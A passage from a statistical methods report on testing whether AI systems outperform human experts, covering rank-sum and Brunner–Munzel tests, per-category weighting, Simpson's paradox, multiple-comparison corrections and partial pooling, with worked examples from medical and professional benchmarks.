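The extra condition comes from how the test calculates its p-value. Shuffling the labels simulates chance correctly only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that swapping labels would not change their joint distribution under the null hypothesis. Suppose that experts' scores range widely around 60% while all the systems score very close to 60%. The probability of superiority is 0.5, but the labels are not interchangeable, because a score of 80% almost certainly belongs to an expert.

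The test is also poor at detecting this kind of difference. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated pairs of groups with the same centre, where one group was 30 times as spread out as the other. With 1,000 scores in each group, the estimated probability of superiority averaged 0.50001 over 10,000 simulations. Grendár concludes that the usual null hypothesis of equal distributions is wrong and that the test actually tests whether the probability of superiority is 0.5. *Detection coherence of tests* (2026) describes such cases as a blind spot, because the distributions differ but the test cannot reliably detect the difference.

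Grendár is right about what the test can detect, but the test still calculates its p-value by assuming that both groups' scores have the same distribution. In the same simulation, the probability of superiority was exactly 0.5, but the estimates varied about 20% more than the standard formula assumes. That is enough to give a significant result in about one study in ten instead of one in twenty. A low p-value is therefore good evidence that the two groups' scores differ in some way, but not that one group tends to score higher, unless their spreads are similar or the researchers use a test that allows for unequal spread.

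### Why it does not compare means or medians

The rank-sum test compares medians if the two distributions have the same shape and one is shifted up or down. In general it does not, although many guides, including *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, describe it that way. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives real and constructed examples of this failure and recommends the probability of superiority as a summary instead.

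An example from Karch shows how the two can differ. In the first group of patients, 40% did not improve and 60% improved slightly. In the second group, 60% improved slightly and 40% lost all their symptoms. The median patient in both groups improved slightly. But a random patient from the second group did better than one from the first 64% of the time and never did worse, so with ties counted as half, the probability of superiority is 0.82. Karch also simulated two groups with equal medians but differently shaped distributions. The rank-sum test gave a significant result more often as the samples grew, and almost every time when they were large enough.

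A system can outscore most experts and still score below their mean. Suppose nine out of ten experts score 50% and the tenth scores 95%, which gives a mean of 54.5%. A system that scores 53% outscores 90% of the experts but is below their mean. A rank-sum test is suitable for a claim about how the system compares with a randomly chosen expert, but not for one about the experts' mean.

Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, shows that the rank-sum test and Welch's t-test can give very different results in large samples. The simulations compared skewed distributions with equal means and equal medians but standard deviations that differed by 10%. With 1,000 observations in each group, the rank-sum test found a significant difference 99% of the time for one type of distribution and 28% for another. Welch's t-test, which compares means and allows for unequal spread,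 did so about 5% of the time, as expected when the means are equal.

The test was right to reject 99% of the time, because the probability of superiority in that case was 0.56 and there was enough data to detect it. Reporting the result as a difference in averages would be a mistake. Few studies have 1,000 experts, and the problem is smaller in small groups, but it doesn't disappear. Across 32 combinations of skew and spread for the first type of distribution, the rank-sum test rejected 9% of the time with ten observations per group and 18% with 25.

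### The smallest possible p-value

When the groups are small, the ranks can be split between them in only a few ways, which limits how low the p-value can go. The lowest two-sided p-value is two divided by the number of possible splits, and it occurs only when every score in one group is above every score in the other.

| AI systems | Experts | Arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
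| 1 | 8 | 9 | 22% |
| 1 | 39 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 45 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 220 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 1,287 | 0.2% |

With seven or fewer scores in total, the two-sided p-value is always above 5%, as noted in the dental guide. The limit is most severe when a study tests a single model. With *m* experts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2 ÷ (*m* + 1), so even if the model beats every expert, the study needs 39 of them to reach 5%. A one-sided test needs 19.

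The rank-sum test tests whether the model's score could have come from the same distribution as the experts' scores. If it did, the model would have a one in nine chance of outscoring all eight experts.

Researchers with one model usually want to know instead whether it scores higher than most experts. They can use a sign test, which treats the model's score as a fixed mark and counts how many experts fall below it. If half of all experts were above the mark and half below, the chance that eight out of eight would land on the same side is 2 ÷ 2⁸, or 0.8%, so eight experts all scoring below the model is strong evidence that it beats the median expert. The rank-sum p-value of 22% is also correct, because a score that is the best of nine is not unusual for an expert.

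### Why extra runs don't help

Researchers may try to get around the limit by running one model several times. If three runs all score higher than all nine experts, the table gives a two-sided p-value of 2 ÷ 220, or 0.9%. The LitQA2 comparison described earlier also had three runs and nine people, but it used a t-test.

The p-value of 0.9% is wrong because the runs are nearly identical. Suppose the model is no better than a randomly chosen expert, and its three runs give almost the same score. If it scores above all nine experts on one run, it will do so on the other two. The chance of this is one in ten, and the chance that the model scores either above or below all the experts is one in five. The correct two-sided p-value is therefore about 20%. With ten runs, the calculated p-value would fall to about 0.002%, but the correct one would still be about 20%.

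Runs of one model are not exchangeable with people. Shuffling the labels is valid only if any three of the 12 scores could equally well have been the model's, including the lowest, a middle one and the highest. Three runs of one model would hardly ever be so far apart. Researchers should average the runs into a single score for each model.

### Unequal spread and the Brunner–Munzel test

If experts' and systems' scores vary by different amounts, the effect on a rank-sum test depends on which group is larger. *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem in Small Samples* (Nowak, Pauly and Brunner, 2022) reports simulations of two groups with a true probability of superiority of 0.5, one with three times the standard deviation of the other. A good test would give a significant result in 5% of these simulations.

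| Size of less variable group | Size of more variable group | Rank-sum test | Brunner–Munzel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 15 | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 45 | 1.6% | 5.0% |

If experts vary more than systems, a study with 45 experts and 15 systems would produce too few significant results and might miss a real difference. A study with 15 experts and 45 systems would produce more than twice as many false positives as intended.

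The Brunner–Munzel test avoids this by estimating the uncertainty from each group separately. For the worked example, it goes as follows:

1. For each expert, find the share of systems that scored higher. From the lowest-scoring expert to the highest, the shares are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their variance is 0.0507.
2. For each system, find the share of experts that scored lower. The shares are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1, and their variance is 0.0438.
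3. Calculate the standard error of the probability of superiority: √(0.0507 ÷ 8 + 0.0438 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.123.
4. Divide the distance from 0.5 by the standard error: (0.825 − 0.5) ÷ 0.123 ≈ 2.65.

Software compares the result with a *t* distribution, which is slightly wider than the normal curve. Smaller groups give fewer degrees of freedom, which makes the curve wider. Here the distribution has about 9.2 degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p-value is 2.6%.

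Karch recommends the Brunner–Munzel test as the default whenever researchers would otherwise use a rank-sum test. Karch argues that two groups can easily have a probability of superiority of 0.5 but different spreads, and the rank-sum test can then give too many false positives however large the study is. In Karch's simulations, the Brunner–Munzel test's false positive rate was never above 6%, while the rank-sum test's ranged from 3% to 10% even in the largest samples.

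The Brunner–Munzel test sacrifices little power. When the rank-sum test's assumptions held, the two tests' power differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The rank-sum test did better mainly when the data were skewed and the groups were unequal in size, by up to ten points. Karch also advises against choosing a test by first checking the data for equal spread, because this two-stage procedure distorts the error rates, so researchers should choose the test in their written plan.

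### Where the Brunner–Munzel test struggles

The 2.6% in the example is too low, because the *t* distribution is only a rough approximation with groups this small. Karch recommends a permutation version if there are fewer than ten scores in each group. This version calculates the Brunner–Munzel statistic for every possible arrangement of the labels, as the exact rank-sum test does with the rank total. In 32 of the 1,287 arrangements, the statistic is at least as high as the observed 2.65, so the two-sided p-value is 64 ÷ 1,287, or 4.97%.

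The same 13 scores have now given two-sided p-values of 6.5%, 2.6% and 4.97%. Only the first is above 5%, so a researcher who calculated all three could choose whether to report a significant result. The evidence is moderate in each case and hardly differs in strength.

In *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025) find that in small groups, the ordinary Brunner–Munzel test gives slightly too many false positives at a 5% threshold and clearly too many at 0.5%. This matters for studies that make several comparisons, because correcting for them means using a stricter threshold for each.

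The confidence interval can also include impossible values. In an example from Schüürhuis and colleagues with groups of ten and seven, the estimated probability of superiority was 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.05. For the 13 scores above, the same method gives an interval from 0.55 to 1.10. Schüürhuis and colleagues propose a new test whose intervals stay between 0 and 1. In their simulations, it controlled false positives better than the Brunner–Munzel test, with similar power.

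Another way to keep the interval within range is to calculate it on a logarithmic scale. *Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation Integrated into Pants*, a trial of pain relief after hip surgery, used this formula:

log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) ± 1.96 × SE ÷ (θ(1 − θ)),

where θ is the probability of superiority and SE is its standard error. Converting the two ends back gives an interval of 0.47 to 0.96 for the worked example. This interval includes 0.5 although the ordinary Brunner–Munzel p-value is below 5%, because the two use different approximations. Schüürhuis and colleagues mention this mismatch as a drawback of the method.

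The test cannot be computed if every system scores higher than every expert, because all the shares in steps 1 and 2 are then 1, their variance is zero, and the last step divides by zero. Nowak and colleagues exclude fully separated groups from their theory for this reason. Such groups were very rare in the simulations, but a comparison between strong models and a few experts can easily produce them. The exact rank-sum test still works, provided the systems really are distinct. For a single model, researchers can give an interval for the share of experts it beats. If it beats nine out of nine, the 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 100%.

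### Ranking individual answers

Some researchers put every right or wrong answer into a rank-sum test instead of one score per person. Since an answer can only be 0 or 1, there is almost nothing to rank. The test reduces to a comparison of two percentages:

probability of superiority = 0.5 + (model's accuracy − experts' accuracy) ÷ 2.

In the ten-question example near the start of this report, the five experts gave 30 correct answers out of 50 and the model gave 21 out of 30 over three runs. Pairing each model answer with each expert answer makes 1,500 pairs. The model is right and the expert wrong in 21 × 20 = 420 of them, the reverse is true in 9 × 30 = 270, and the other 810 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the probability of superiority is (420 + 405) ÷ 1,500 = 0.55, matching the formula's result for accuracies of 70% and 60%. The rank-sum test and the ordinary test for two proportions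 both give a p-value of about 37%.

So ranking adds nothing, and the rank-sum test doesn't account for clustering, unlike the design effect and the mixed-effects models described earlier. If the researchers ran the model 300 times instead of three and it was still right 70% of the time, the p-value would fall from 37% to 13% without any new experts or questions.

The probability of superiority is also hard to interpret here. For single answers, a value of 0.55 means a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy, because more than half of the pairs are ties. The same value would be a tiny advantage if it described people's overall scores.

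### Reporting the result

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it can't show alone whether the difference is large. Karch analyses a survey in which 14,430 women and 12,199 men said how often they had felt depressed. The p-value was below 0.1%, but the probability that a random man had felt depressed more often than a random woman was 0.45, close to the 0.5 that would mean neither sex tended to feel depressed more often.

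Every p-value should therefore come with an effect size and a confidence interval. The result of the worked example could be reported as "The five systems tended to outscore the eight experts (probability of superiority 0.825, 95% interval 0.47 to 0.96; exact rank-sum test, two-sided p = 0.065)." Readers can then see that the observed advantage was large but that eight experts and five systems are too few to measure it precisely.

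Some papers report the same effect as odds or as Cliff's delta. The odds are 0.825 / 0.175 = 4.7, so the systems won 4.7 times as many pairs as they lost. Cliff's delta is 0.825 − 0.175 = 0.65, and it would be zero if neither group tended to score higher.

### Choosing a method

The right test depends on the claim and on how the scores were collected. *Choosing statistical test* lists questions to ask, such as whether the observations are independent and what kind of scale they are on. For comparisons with experts, the main alternatives to the rank-sum and Brunner–Munzel tests work as follows.

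Welch's t-test suits a claim about average scores. In the worked example, the systems averaged 67.4 and the experts 59.0, a difference of 8.4 points (95% interval −0.6 to 17.4, p = 0.064). Karch advises letting the question decide between this test, which compares averages, and the Brunner–Munzel test, which compares randomly chosen individuals.

For the paired differences described earlier, with one difference per expert, a paired t-test checks whether the average is zero. A common alternative, the signed-rank test, ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. But *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) points out that this test assumes the differences are symmetric around zero. Suppose a model leads 18 experts by two points each and trails two others by 18 points each. The average difference is zero, yet the signed-rank test gives a p-value of about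 0.8%. More data would not fix this, so a paired t-test is safer for a claim about averages, as long as there are enough experts.

McNemar's test compares two sets of right-or-wrong answers to the same questions, such as one model's answers and an expert panel's. It uses only the questions on which one side was right and the other wrong. Suppose that out of 200 questions, the model alone is right on 35 and the panel alone on 15. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 50 questions would be equally likely to favor the model or the panel, and the chance of a split at least this uneven is 0.7%. The model's lead is 20 ÷ 200, or ten percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 17. The test treats the panel as fixed and the questions as independent.

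With one model and many experts, the most useful result is often the model's percentile among the experts. On the Spanish neurology examination described earlier, GPT-4 ranked seventeenth among 120 neurologists. If 16 of them scored higher and the other 104 lower, it outscored 87%. The 95% Wilson interval is 79% to 92%, which estimates the share it would outscore in a wider population of similar neurologists on the same questions.

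The table lists a method for each layout. If the questions cover several subjects, researchers may also need to compare scores within each subject, for example with a stratified rank-sum test.

| Data and claim | Method | Report with the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate systems and several experts, one score each, with similar spread | Exact rank-sum test | Probability of superiority and its interval |
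| The same, but the spread may differ | Brunner–Munzel test, or its permutation version for groups smaller than ten | Probability of superiority and its interval |
| The same, but the claim is about averages | Welch's t-test | Difference between the means and its interval |
| One model and several experts, with a difference for each expert on the same questions | Paired t-test, or signed-rank test if the differences are symmetric | Average difference and its interval |
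| One model and one expert or panel, with right-or-wrong answers to the same questions | McNemar's test | Difference in accuracy and its interval |
| One model and many experts, one score each | Model's percentile among the experts, with a sign test if needed | Share of experts beaten and its interval |

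## Handling differences between subject categories

When a test covers several subjects, the overall score can hide large differences between them. Experts specialise, so a cardiologist may know far more about hearts than about skin. Models are uneven too, though often in different subjects. In the worst case, the weaker side gets the higher overall score.

### A lead that reverses in the total

Suppose researchers have few expert hours and spend most of them on hard questions. The model has no such limit and answers 100 questions of each kind.

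| | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 18 of 20 (90%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Hard questions | 36 of 80 (45%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All questions | 54 of 100 (54%) | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |

The experts lead by five points on easy questions and five on hard ones but trail by 8.5 points overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs because 80% of the experts' questions were hard, compared with half of the model's. When both sides answer the same mix of easy and hard questions, a side that leads in every category also leads overall.

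The repair is to give each category the same weight for both sides. With half the weight on each, the experts score (90 + 45) ÷ 2 = 67.5% and the model scores (85 + 40) ÷ 2 = 62.5%. For any number of categories,

weighted difference = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> × *d*<sub>c</sub>, with standard error √(Σ *w*<sub>c</sub>² × SE<sub>c</sub>²),

where *d*<sub>c</sub> is the difference between the two sides in category *c*, SE<sub>c</sub> is its standard error, and the weights *w*<sub>c</sub> add up to 1. The formula for the standard error assumes that the categories are independent.

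In the example, the standard error of the difference between the model and the experts is 7.6 points for easy questions and 7.4 for hard ones, even if all the answers are independent. The weighted difference has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from a 15-point lead for the experts to a 5-point lead for the model. Reweighting removes the model's false lead, but there is too little data to show that the experts are better.

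The same problem arises in clinical trials that enrol different kinds of patients. According to *Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations*, it may be more efficient to calculate the difference within each subgroup and then weight the differences by subgroup size.

Researchers should sort the questions into categories before anyone answers them. If they label a question "hard" because the experts got it wrong, the experts will do badly on hard questions by definition.

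### Choosing and reporting the weights

The experts lead by five points in both categories of the example, so their overall lead is five points whatever the weights. When the gaps differ between categories, the weights affect the size of the overall difference and sometimes its direction. The weights should match the mix of cases in a hospital for a claim about hospital work, or the mix of questions in an examination for a claim about that examination. Equal weights suit a claim about breadth, but they make the total less precise because a category with ten questions counts as much as one with 200.

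Weights can change the ranking of leading models. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of professional tasks from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Experts wrote the tasks and a marking list for each, usually with 15 to 40 points. The table shows two models' scores on a sample of 245 tasks.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 73.3% | 84.7% |
| Law | 65.5% | 64.8% |
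| Education | 58.0% | 59.3% |
| Engineering and applied sciences | 49.6% | 42.8% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| Published overall score | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Equal weight for these five fields | 65.9% | 66.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the higher published score, but GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead if the five fields with separate results count equally. The published score also includes computer science and healthcare, which had too few tasks to report separately. Both gaps between the models are small for a test of this size. The differences between fields are much larger. For example, GPT-5.4's scores for finance and engineering are 42 points apart.

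All 14 models in the published results did worst in engineering, so its tasks may be harder. Without expert scores for each field, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.4's 43% in engineering is far below a typical engineer's score or far above it.

Reweighting can also show how much of a low score comes from the kinds of questions in a category. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 43,282 questions from seven industrial sectors. Every model did best in electric power and worst in metallurgy. The top model, GPT-6-sol, scored 87.6% in electric power and 78.3% in metallurgy. But 43% of the basic recall questions in metallurgy asked for a specific number, compared with 8% in electric power, and all 18 models scored lowest on this type of recall question. Giving every sector the same mix of question types reduced metallurgy's average shortfall on automatically marked questions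 from 9.1 points to 5.4, so the mix explained about 40% of the gap.

For each category, a report should give the number of questions, the models' and experts' scores, and the weight, so that readers can apply their own weights. The researchers should choose the main weights in their written plan and show the result under at least one alternative set.

### Matching specialists to their own category

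If every expert answers every category, most of the answers come from people working outside their specialty. In the invented example near the start of this report, the geneticists scored 73% in their own field and the pharmacologists 80% in theirs. Weighting the two fields equally gives an average of 77% for experts answering in their own fields. The model's 70% is seven points below that average, although it is ten points above the average expert's score across both fields.

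Both comparisons are legitimate, but they support different claims. The unmatched score measures how well one specialist answers questions from every category, and the matched score how well specialists do when each question reaches the right one, as it should in a hospital with a good referral system.

For BrainBench, a test of predicting neuroscience results, Luo and colleagues drew each participant's questions at random from all five subfields instead of matching them to the participant's expertise, so someone who studies molecules could get a question about behaviour. This kept the mix of questions fair, but the study can't show how the models compare with experts answering questions only from their own subfield.

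Matching leaves few people in each category. Suppose 30 experts answer 20 questions each and their scores have a standard deviation of 13.6 points, as in the earlier sample-size example. If the researchers divide the experts evenly among ten categories, each category's average comes from three people and has a standard error of 7.9 points. The average over all ten equally weighted categories has a standard error of only 2.5 points. The study can therefore support a claim about specialists overall, but hardly any claims about single subjects.

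Researchers can measure how much it helps to match experts with questions in their field by also giving each expert some randomly chosen questions from outside it. This also shows whether the categories are sensible. If geneticists do as well on pharmacology questions as pharmacologists do, there is little reason to separate the two categories.

### The Polish medical examination

An older study, *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (Bean, Korgul and colleagues, 2023), shows how uncertain the results for single categories can be. It compared models with people who sat Poland's medical licensing examination, and a later revision added newer models such as GPT-4o. The test consists of 874 five-option questions from five sittings between 2021 and 2023. About 8,000 medical students and graduates took each sitting, so the human standard is the average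 candidate for a licence rather than the average specialist.

GPT-4o scored 84.2% overall, and the candidates averaged 82.1%. The table adds a 95% Wilson interval for GPT-4o's accuracy in each category and a two-sided p-value for its difference from the candidates' average, both calculated from the published figures.

| Category | Questions | Candidates | GPT-4o | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
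| Psychiatry | 61 | 75.6% | 86.9% | 76–93% | 4% |
| Public health | 34 | 82.3% | 94.1% | 81–98% | 7% |
| Bioethics and medical law | 46 | 83.6% | 73.9% | 60–84% | 8% |
| Family medicine | 87 | 81.6% | 74.7% | 65–83% | 10% |
| Internal diseases | 168 | 83.3% | 87.5% | 82–92% | 14% |
| Surgery | 118 | 82.2% | 86.4% | 79–91% | 23% |
| Emergency medicine | 79 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 77–92% | 45% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 124 | 83.1% | 85.5% | 78–91% | 48% |
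| Medical jurisprudence | 31 | 84.1% | 80.6% | 64–91% | 60% |
| Paediatrics | 126 | 81.5% | 82.5% | 75–88% | 76% |

The candidates' averages differ by less than nine points across categories, while GPT-4o's scores range over 20 points. However, the largest category has only 168 questions, and most of GPT-4o's intervals are more than ten points wide. Psychiatry is the only category in which the candidates' average falls outside GPT-4o's interval. These calculations treat the candidates' averages as exact. This is reasonable with respect to which people were sampled, because there were thousands of them, but a different set of questions would have changed their averages as well as GPT-4o's scores.

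All seven leading models scored below the candidates in both legal categories. Bean and colleagues suggest that the models learned about the laws of many countries, particularly the United States, while the examination asks about Polish law. The seven results are not independent, because the models answered the same 77 legal questions and tended to miss the same ones. But some gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Llama 3.1 and Phi 3, two of the weaker models, each scored 52.2% on bioethics and medical law, 31 points below the candidates.

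GPT-4o scored 7.2 points below the candidates on legal questions, which make up 9% of the test, and 3.0 points above them on all other questions. The candidates would lead overall if the legal categories carried more than about 29% of the weight.

### Intervals for small categories

The Wilson interval for *x* correct answers out of *n* is

[*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*),

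where *p* = *x* ÷ *n*, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. GPT-4o answered 32 of the 34 public health questions correctly, so *p* is 0.941. The formula gives 0.896 ± 0.087, or 81% to 98%. The centre is lower than the observed 94.1% because the formula moves it towards 50%, and it moves further when there are fewer questions.

The usual interval, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from 86% to an impossible 102%. It would also exclude the candidates' 82.3%, which would make GPT-4o's lead look better established than it is.

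A large benchmark can still have too few questions to support a claim about one category. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the subtasks of a large benchmark are too different to treat as one big sample, so each needs an interval suited to its own size. They mention FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a model solves both problems in a two-problem category, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 34% to 100%.

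### Combining rank-sum tests across categories

Researchers who have one score per person or system in each category may want to know whether AI systems tend to outscore experts across all categories. Ranking all the scores together would mix ability with difficulty, because scores from an easy category would take the top ranks. *On the combination of independent two sample tests of Wilcoxon* (van Elteren, 1960) covers data collected under different conditions, where each group alone is often too small to support a conclusion. Its method calculates the rank-sum statistic within each group and adds up the results with suitable weights.

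Suppose a hospital compares three AI tools for radiology with four radiologists, and four other tools for pathology with ten pathologists.

| | Tools | Experts | Tools' rank total | Expected total | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 3 | 4 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 1/8 |
| Pathology | 4 | 10 | 42 | 30 | 50 | 1/15 |

SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure*, a software manual, sets out the calculation:

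1. Rank the scores separately in each category and add up the tools' ranks.
2. Multiply each total by 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of scores in that category, and add the results: 17/8 + 42/15 = 4.925.
3. Do the same with the totals expected if the tools and experts were equally good: 12/8 + 30/15 = 3.5.
4. Multiply each variance by its squared weight and add the results: 8/64 + 50/225 = 0.347.
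5. Calculate *z* = (4.925 − 3.5) ÷ √0.347 = 2.42.

The two-sided p-value is 1.6%. With the same normal approximation, the separate tests give 7.7% for radiology and 9.0% for pathology, so neither is significant alone.

Without the weights, large categories would dominate, because their rank totals vary more. Pathology would account for 86% of the variance in this example, compared with 64% after weighting. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) warns that simply adding rank statistics from groups of different sizes may in effect ignore the small ones.

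The tools outscored radiologists in 92% of pairings and pathologists in 80%. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) links van Elteren's test to a weighted average of the win probabilities in each category. Here that average, the chance that a tool outscores an expert in the same category, is 84%.

The test assumes that the categories are independent, which is rarely true in a comparison with general-purpose models, because the same models usually answer every category even if specialists answer only their own. Suppose the five systems and eight experts from the earlier rank-sum example answered questions in five categories and finished in the same order each time. The stratified test would multiply the original *z* of 1.90 by √5 and give a p-value of about 0.002%, down from 6.5%, even though the study would still have only 13 independent participants. *Accurate and efficient P-values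 for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* likewise states the general form of these tests for independent clusters.

If the same specialists and systems appear in every category, researchers can calculate one weighted score for each specialist and system and run an ordinary rank-sum or Brunner–Munzel test on those scores. If only the systems appear in every category, it is usually better to treat them as fixed and compare each one with the specialists separately.

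### When each category counts as one observation

Some researchers calculate the difference between the model and the experts in each category, then run a signed-rank test on those differences. With five categories, this test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If neither side were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour the model or the experts, which makes 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. Even when the model leads in all five, the p-value is 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625. With six categories, the minimum is 2 ÷ 64, or about 0.031.

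In BrainBench, all 15 models beat the experts in each of the five subfields, and the overall gap of 18 points is far too large to be due to chance. Yet a signed-rank test on any one model's five differences would give a p-value of 0.0625. The test discards most of the evidence because it counts each subfield as one observation, however many people and questions it contains. Pooling the 15 models' results to get 75 differences would be no better, since the differences are not independent when all the models answered the same questions and were compared with the same experts.

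A signed-rank test on categories also treats them as a random sample from a larger population. BrainBench's subfields are all five sections of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, so they are not a sample from a larger set. An analysis of individual people and questions that treats the categories as fixed makes better use of the data.

### Correcting for several tests

Testing each category separately raises the chance of at least one false positive. If there are ten categories, the model and the experts are equally good in all of them, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is usually lower when the same people answer questions in every category, because the results tend to be correlated.

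The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection, keeping the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported as significant.

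The table applies both to five invented p-values.

| Category | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 0.004 | 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.010 | Yes | 1 × 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 | Yes |
| Toxicology | 0.011 | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 | Yes | 2 × 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.02 | Yes |
| Genetics | 0.031 | 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.017 | No | 3 × 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.03 | Yes |
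| Virology | 0.033 | 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025 | No | 4 × 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.04 | Yes |
| Surgery | 0.200 | 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.050 | No | 5 × 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.05 | No |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold, so genetics and every category after it are not significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, here virology's, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. This includes genetics, although its p-value of 0.031 is slightly above its own threshold. Only cardiology would be significant under Bonferroni's correction.

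Holm's method suits firm claims, such as "the model outperforms specialists in toxicology". The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a search for subjects that deserve a follow-up study, where a few false leads do little harm. It is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change a published conclusion. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with 17 other models and used Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05 ÷ 17, or 0.0029. The p-value for Qwen-Plus was 0.011, so they found no significant difference between it and GPT-5. The difference would have been significant under Holm's method, which starts with the smallest p-values. Fifteen were below 0.001 and would have passed, leaving two tests and a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.025, for Qwen-Plus.

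In the Polish study, the smallest of the ten p-values for GPT-4o is 4%. Both correction methods start from a threshold of 0.5%, and none of the ten differences is significant under either.

When categories share participants, resampling can account for the overlap. The paper on clinical trials with overlapping populations uses this approach to estimate how the test statistics vary together if no treatment works. Researchers comparing a model with experts can similarly resample participants, keeping each participant's scores from all categories together.

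### Testing whether the gaps differ

Suppose a report says that GPT-4o beat the candidates in psychiatry (p = 4%) but not in public health (p = 7%). These results don't show a particular strength in psychiatry, because the model's lead was 11.3 points there and 11.8 in public health. The public health lead missed the significance threshold because it rests on 34 questions, compared with 61 in psychiatry.

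To claim that the gaps differ, researchers have to compare them directly. An interaction test does this:

*z* = (gap in category 1 − gap in category 2) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The standard errors are 5.5 points for psychiatry and 6.5 for public health, which combine to 8.5 for the difference. So *z* is −0.5 ÷ 8.5, or about −0.06, and the p-value is about 0.95. This result gives no evidence that the model's advantage differs between the two subjects.

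The same test gives some evidence that GPT-4o was weaker on legal questions. Its 7.2-point deficit there and its 3.0-point lead elsewhere differ by 10.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.4 and a p-value of about 2%. However, the results are part of the reason for singling out legal questions, so this p-value overstates the evidence. A test of whether all ten gaps are equal, which doesn't depend on picking a split, gives a p-value of about 6%.

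The formula assumes the two gaps are independent. If the same experts answered questions in both categories, researchers can instead calculate the gap between each expert and the AI model in each category, subtract one gap from the other, and run a one-sample t-test on the differences. In a mixed-effects model, they can add a term for each category's difficulty and another for the AI model's extra advantage in that category, then test whether the extra advantages are all zero.

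Interaction tests, which check whether the gap between the model and the experts differs between categories, need a lot of data. If two categories are the same size, the difference between their gaps has twice the standard error of the average gap, so detecting a difference of a given size takes about four times as many observations as detecting an average gap of that size.

### Partial pooling

A category with 34 questions gives a noisy estimate, but the overall average hides real differences between subjects. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It uses a hierarchical model, which treats an AI model's true accuracies in the various categories as draws from a common distribution. This moves each category's estimate towards the overall average, and moves the estimates for small categories the most.

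Bowyer and colleagues use a model of this kind to simulate tests with several tasks. Each category's accuracy comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with an average of θ. A number *d* describes how similar the categories are, and a large *d* means that they are nearly the same. If θ and *d* are known, the estimate for a category with *x* correct answers out of *n* is

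(*d* × θ + *x*) ÷ (*d* + *n*).

This is the accuracy the model would have if it had answered *d* extra questions in that category at its average rate, θ. For GPT-4o on the Polish examination, θ is about 0.842. Comparing the spread of its ten scores with the spread expected from chance alone gives a rough *d* of 125, so the model's true accuracy in a typical category differs from its average by only about three percentage points.

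| Category | Questions | Observed accuracy | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 34 | 94.1% | 86.3% |
| Internal diseases | 168 | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| Bioethics and medical law | 46 | 73.9% | 81.4% |

After pooling, GPT-4o's result in public health is level with its result in internal diseases, although public health had seemed to be its best subject by a wide margin. Ten categories are too few to estimate *d* precisely, so a full analysis would use Bayesian software that accounts for uncertainty in both *d* and θ and gives an interval for each category.

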